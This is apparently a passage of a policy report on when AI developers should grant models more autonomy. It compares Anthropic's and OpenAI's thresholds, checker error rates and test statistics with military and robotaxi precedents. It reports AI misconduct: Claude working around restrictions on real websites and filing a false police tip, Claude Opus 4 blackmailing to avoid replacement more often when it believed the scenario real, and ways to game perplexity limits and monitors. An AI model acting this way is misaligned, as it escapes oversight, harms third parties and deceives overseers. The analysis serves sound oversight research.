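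METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that, on an index combining benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

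These figures support a real acceleration but can't distinguish 1.9 times the old rate from 2 times, so they alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. That would satisfy the automation part of the condition, which requires only that a substantial contribution be plausible.

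The public can't check METR's reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to double the pace of AI research would be useful to the competitors Anthropic worries about. The redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets.

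METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. It could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The terms were worse for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. However, Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

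### The declaration of 10 November

Anthropic used a securities filing for its stock market listing to announce that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

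The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns where the research is heading rather than a single model.

Using a forecast was the cautious choice, because benchmark scores come out after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who had already concluded from METR's findings that the threshold looked crossed. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and the evidence METR could not share included forecasts for future models. The filing also did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

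Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists what it plans to do at that point:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers
- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- assess the models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their inner workings
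- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all of this, with review by at least one independent party.

The list has no deadlines, and some of the work had begun months earlier. A separate clause requires full external review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic based its determination on future models, so it is unclear whether any existing model triggers that clause. Whatever the reviewers find, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the risk that competitors would create anyway, they also need approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body with no financial stake in Anthropic.

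METR's work is the most thorough outside check of a stated condition in the cases so far. But it could not have blocked anything, because Anthropic had made so little depend on the result. In the filing, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met its own threshold.

### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

Anthropic did slow down later that month, though its policy didn't clearly require it to. On 30 November, the company paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

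In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for internal AI research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself "as an experiment". Amodei opposes a general pause, however, calling it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

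An evaluator inside the company with access to its logs can easily verify a waiting period. But the period ends on a set date whatever the tests show, so a model that did badly in safety tests on day 13 could begin research on day 15 unless another rule stopped it. The wait is most useful for making time for tests, and 14 days is not much. METR needed eleven weeks to assess the acceleration at Anthropic, which would fit within 90 days, although checking one model might take less time.

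A waiting period of 14 or 60 days would delay AI progress only modestly, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the reason for the modest delay is sound. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two".

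Critics wanted more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which six more generations of Claude lead to dangerous capabilities, so that fourteen days for each would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one.

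### OpenAI's proposed limits and perplexity

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal the same day, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This would bring back something like the 2023 levels, but across the industry.

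The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next words in a passage of N words the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that falls fairly smoothly as models improve, so a developer could anticipate reaching a limit.

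Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

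A developer could game a perplexity measure by making its model look weaker than it is. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 90% has a perplexity of about 1.1. If the developer flattens the probabilities so that the right word gets 60%, the perplexity rises to about 1.7, but the right word is still the model's first choice, so the model can answer just as well. An inspector with full access could catch this, but reinforcement learning is harder to deal with because it is an ordinary part of training.

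Kaplan's objection is a stronger argument against using perplexity as the only measure than against having agreed limits. A set of tests that the developers had not seen in advance would be harder to game, though somebody would have to keep replacing them. Even a perfect measure would show only when safeguards are due, so OpenAI's proposal would still need a standard for adequate safeguards and someone to apply it.

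### More autonomy as trust grows

Developers' conditions for letting a model act without approval are much vaguer. Anthropic writes in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, that it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour improves. It treats giving them irrevocable power in high-stakes matters as a much bigger step. It doesn't specify a test or an error rate for either step, or say who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

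OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI wants models to follow what people intend, within firm limits and under human oversight. It says it relies less on detailed rules because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. But a model's greater capability doesn't show that it has good judgment. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE Journal described in September, sets fixed limits, requiring the company's models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

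In practice, users make many of the decisions about how much freedom a model gets. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a person's computer. By default it asks before taking many of these actions, which keeps the person in the loop. The user can also turn on automatic approval for everything and either watch the agent work, which moves the person onto the loop, or leave it unattended.

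*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

The rise in interruptions is encouraging because it suggests that people were still supervising the agent and had not stopped paying attention, as Hawley feared Patriot crews would. But the experienced users may differ from those who tried the tool and gave up, and the figures don't show how many harmful actions anyone caught. These users relaxed control because their experience went well or because approving every step was tedious, not because the agent had passed a test.

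Asking users for approval may not have protected them much. In March Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests. That rate could be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless, but users may also have stopped reading them, like the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender listed.

Anthropic's answer was an "auto mode", in which another AI model checks each risky action and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user wanted. Unusually, the company published an error rate for the checker, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic presented the mode as safer than approving everything automatically and riskier than careful review by a person. The most important comparison is with the hurried review people actually do, but nobody seems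 to have measured how many of the 52 cases that would have caught.

### Internet access withdrawn

In October 2026 Anthropic withdrew some freedom it had already given its models. On 9 October it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

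In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam. According to The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The suspension is a clear example of a developer restoring control because of evidence. It also caused fairly little disruption, because evaluators can often replace the live internet with a simulated copy, although a model may behave differently if it can tell that the websites are fake. Customers who rely on an agent to book travel or fix a website would lose the service if the agent lost internet access.

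Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a condition before the incidents for giving Claude live access in evaluations, or one since then for restoring it. It could set one fairly easily. If it wanted fewer than one unintended action per 10,000 tasks, then by the rule of three Claude would have to complete about 30,000 varied tasks in a simulated internet without any. Someone would also have to examine what Claude did in each task, because unintended actions would go unnoticed if nobody read the logs for two months.

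## How far the military record applies to frontier AI

The military cases could serve as a warning about AI developers, or they could concern machines and organisations too different to compare. As an argument from analogy, the warning runs like this:

1. A body that gains from giving machines more freedom sets the condition for doing so.
2. The same body judges whether the condition holds, and can change it.
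3. Rivals press that body to move faster.
4. So once the condition becomes costly to keep, it tends to give way.

### Which steps hold for developers

The first step clearly holds, because a model that needs less supervision is worth more to its developer. The second mostly holds, because Anthropic wrote the threshold, reworded it several times and decided what would follow from crossing it, although METR had unusual access to Anthropic's evidence.

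AI developers also face pressure from rivals, but most of the leading companies share a government that could make them slow down, whereas two armies at war have no authority above them. Some of the companies' leaders have asked for limits that would bind them all. American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so some of the pressure would remain. Developers also have more time to decide than a crew with a missile twenty seconds away. They can spend another month on a decision about oversight, though they would lose market share.

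The fourth step is the weakest. Its "tends to" is a claim about frequency, but the cases weren't chosen at random. A condition that an army quietly kept for thirty years attracts fewer investigators than an accident does. The developers' record is also mixed. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before keeping it had required any sacrifice, which fits the argument, but it later paused some releases when its policy didn't clearly require it to.

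Few authors seem to have argued in full that the military record applies to frontier AI. CSET's study of automation bias comes fairly close, since it uses Patriot and Aegis to draw lessons for AI in general, but it is mainly about the people who supervise machines rather than those who set the conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the comparison by arguing that American and British policies don't specify how their principles apply to weapons that use modern, adaptive AI. If rules for older weapons fit newer ones badly, the record of a ship's gun may reveal little about a general-purpose model.

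The same paper, however, lists "institutional pressure to avoid challenging flawed AI outputs" among the dangers. That pressure comes from the organisation, so a different machine won't remove it. The lessons about who judges whether a condition has been met probably transfer better, then, than those about how to test it.

### One task or many

Phalanx has a single job, and its testers could list most of the ways it might go wrong. A frontier model may repair software, answer a customer and move money between accounts on the same day, so its reliability can be judged only for a given kind of task.

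Results from one kind of task are a poor guide to another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well two OpenAI models find and exploit weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol had success rates of 14% on easy challenges, 15% on medium ones and 17% on hard ones. The rates for GPT-6 Astra were 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. GPT-5.6 Sol's slightly higher rate on hard challenges than on easy ones may be chance, but it suggests that a task's difficulty for people doesn't reliably predict its difficulty for a model.

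These tests measure attacking skill, but testing for reliability has the same problem. If an agent does 200 kinds of task and its developer wants to show an error rate below one in 1,000 for each, the developer needs 3,000 error-free trials of each kind by the rule of three, or 600,000 in all.

### A test result belongs to one version

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes how quickly a test result can become outdated. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The network had taken five months to design and build,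 and AISI's head had expected it to remain unbroken for much longer.

The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so these figures don't show what an ordinary customer could do. But if a company had let its agents work unsupervised on condition that they couldn't break into a hardened network, GPT-5.6 Sol would have met that condition and its successor would have failed it every time.

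A model's capabilities can change even without a new release. In AISI's tests, a later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. A condition tied to the product's name would not have covered this change. A navy, by contrast, may keep the same gun for years between upgrades, long enough to build up a record.

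Developers have a large advantage over armed forces because their tests are cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, far less than one missile from an Aegis ship.

Easy-to-run tests are less useful if the model behaves differently in them than in real work. A Phalanx gun tracks a practice drone the same way it tracks a missile. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. It did so in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and about 7% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. The model's belief may not have caused the whole difference, since Anthropic did not assign the beliefs at random, and newer models may behave differently. Still, good behavior in an obvious test is weaker evidence than good behavior on work the model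 can't distinguish from a real job.

### An agent that acts a million times a day

Suppose a developer wants to let an agent act without approval and claims that it causes at most one serious failure per million actions. By the rule of three, supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a serious failure. If the agent acts a million times a day, a failure rate of one in a million still means about one serious failure a day.

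| Limit on serious failures | Failures at a million actions a day | Clean, independent trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 a day | 3 million |
| 1 in 365 million | 1 a year | About 1.1 billion |

OpenAI ran a safety simulation of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal tasks, a large test by the standards of weapons programmes. Even if every task had gone perfectly, the result would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 18,000. An agent doing a million such tasks a day could still fail about 56 times daily.

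A task usually contains many actions, so a developer might prefer to count those. But actions in the same task are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start may get everything afterwards wrong. Statisticians allow for this with a rough correction:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of actions, m is the number of actions in each task, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With three million actions, 50 per task and r at 0.2, the divisor is 10.8. The test then provides as much evidence as about 278,000 independent trials, and the limit rises from one failure a day to about eleven.

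Failures on separate tasks can be linked too, because copies of a model share its weaknesses. Hidden instructions on a web page that fool one copy will probably fool many others, and whoever wrote them can put them on more pages. Many failures may then happen at once, in conditions very different from those of the test period.

Someone also has to check the trials for failures, and a person who spent a minute on each of three million actions would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. In practice a developer would use another AI model to check, and every failure it missed would count as a clean trial. With a checker that missed 17% of failures, like the one Anthropic built for Claude Code, the number of trials needed rises to about 3.6 million. Even that figure assumes the misses are random, which is doubtful if the checker and the agent tend to make the same mistakes.

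### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for autonomous cars in three stages, and a company can fail to qualify. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver at the wheel, ready to take over, then tests them with nobody at the wheel, and finally offers them to the public.

California's rule for removing the safety driver from test cars used to be fairly loose. *Manufacturer's Permit to Test Autonomous Vehicles That Do Not Require a Driver*, in the version of the California Code of Regulations that took effect in 2018, required the manufacturer to certify that the car could operate without a driver, describe the roads and conditions it was designed for, notify local authorities, train its remote operators and give the police a plan for dealing with the car. The rule doesn't appear to have set a minimum mileage or a maximum crash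 rate.

California tightened its permit process for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires 50,000 miles of testing for ordinary cars at each of the first two stages, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The DMV can consult outside experts about the safety case, and must deny a testing application that is still deficient after the company has had a reasonable chance to fix it. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company with a permit for public service generally needs another 25,000 miles and an updated safety case to change its operating conditions. The manufacturer still certifies that it "is satisfied" with the safety of its vehicles.

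The mileage requirement can't show that a car is safe. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that a car's crash rate is below about 60 per million miles. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers in its areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. A car would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better. The requirement mainly screens out cars that are obviously unfit.

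Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles for a proper comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had roughly three serious-injury crashes, 95% fewer than the 58 people would have had over the same distance. They had none in three cities, but the significance of that result differs by city.

| City | Driverless miles | Highest plausible rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
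|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

By the rule of three, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles and probably safer in Austin. Atlanta's record alone is still too short to support a conclusion.

Waymo chose how to compare its cars with human drivers, but companies must report the crashes to the federal safety regulator, and outsiders can download the list. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). That advantage is smaller than in Waymo's own comparison but still large. One limitation is that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

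Waymo's figures include only driverless miles, so they all come from after it removed its safety drivers, and no regulator could have asked for them before then. The figures also combine many versions of the software. This is reasonable if each version is a modest improvement on the last, but it would be misleading if versions differed as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, passed the same permit stages but later lost permission to operate without safety drivers. In August 2023 another state regulator let it charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service,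 saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

The DMV's test was, and still is, whether the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", which the 2026 rules leave undefined, according to Inside Global Tech. The DMV did not cite a crash rate that Cruise had exceeded. So a vague condition can still stop a company if somebody outside it has the power to act and there is an earlier stage to return to. But the vagueness would also make it hard for Cruise, or anyone else, to predict what the DMV would consider an unreasonable risk.

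The comparison between robotaxis and frontier AI is also limited. A robotaxi does one task in a defined area and in public, and in those respects it is closer to a ship's gun than to a general-purpose model. When an agent works on its developer's own computers, there are no bystanders to report what it did.

### What a stronger condition would contain

These problems suggest a condition for one kind of action at a time, such as letting an agent install software changes without approval. It would specify:

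- what counts as a serious failure, and how many are acceptable per month at the planned volume
- how many independent tasks the agent must complete, including some that it can't distinguish from real work
- an outside tester who sees the full logs, and a person outside the developer who can refuse
- which version the result covers, and which tests a new version or checkpoint must repeat
- what event brings human approval back, and who will do the approving.

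Suppose a developer accepts at most one serious failure every ten days. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, its failure rate must be below one in 10,000, and showing this takes 30,000 trials without a serious failure. The agent could complete them in a month while people still approved each action. Raising the volume to 10,000 actions a day would require a rate below one in 100,000 and therefore 300,000 such trials, which would take 300 days at 1,000 actions a day. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months.

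Simulated work could shorten the wait if it were realistic enough. Otherwise, the developer has to make each failure less serious. If the agent can change only a copy of the system, and a person can undo any change within an hour, the developer can tolerate more mistakes and needs fewer trials. For agents with wide powers, limiting the harm from each failure is likely to be more practical than proving a tiny failure rate.

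### Thresholds that go out of date or block useful systems

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* warns that fixed rules alone can't keep up with AI and recommends flexible frameworks based on how systems behave. AISI's experience with its hardest network supports this. Carmakers had a similar complaint about a California rule that made them report every time a person or the car switched off the autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped this measure because it gave no meaningful insight into safety, and that it now asks for reports of system failures instead.

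A test can go out of date while the limit it checks still applies. A limit of one serious failure every ten days, for example, would be as meaningful for next year's model as for this year's. A regulator could fix the limit and let independent testers replace the tests as needed, as long as the developer couldn't change either one after seeing the results. California published its reasons and took public comments before changing its measures, which is a good safeguard against convenient redefinitions. But the process took a year from proposal to approval, and an AI developer might release several models in that time.

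The second objection is that strict conditions keep useful machines out of service. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. If California had demanded 14 million clean miles before anyone removed a safety driver, some of those avoided crashes would probably have happened. Strict conditions usually do less harm with an AI agent, because people can keep using it while they approve its actions, though they lose time and the developer loses some sales.

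That reply holds only if human approval catches failures, which is doubtful when people accept nearly every request, as Claude Code's users did. A fair condition would therefore test the human reviewers on the same planted failures, under the usual time pressure. If they missed 40% of the failures and an automatic checker missed 17%, relying on the reviewers instead of the checker would make the system less safe.
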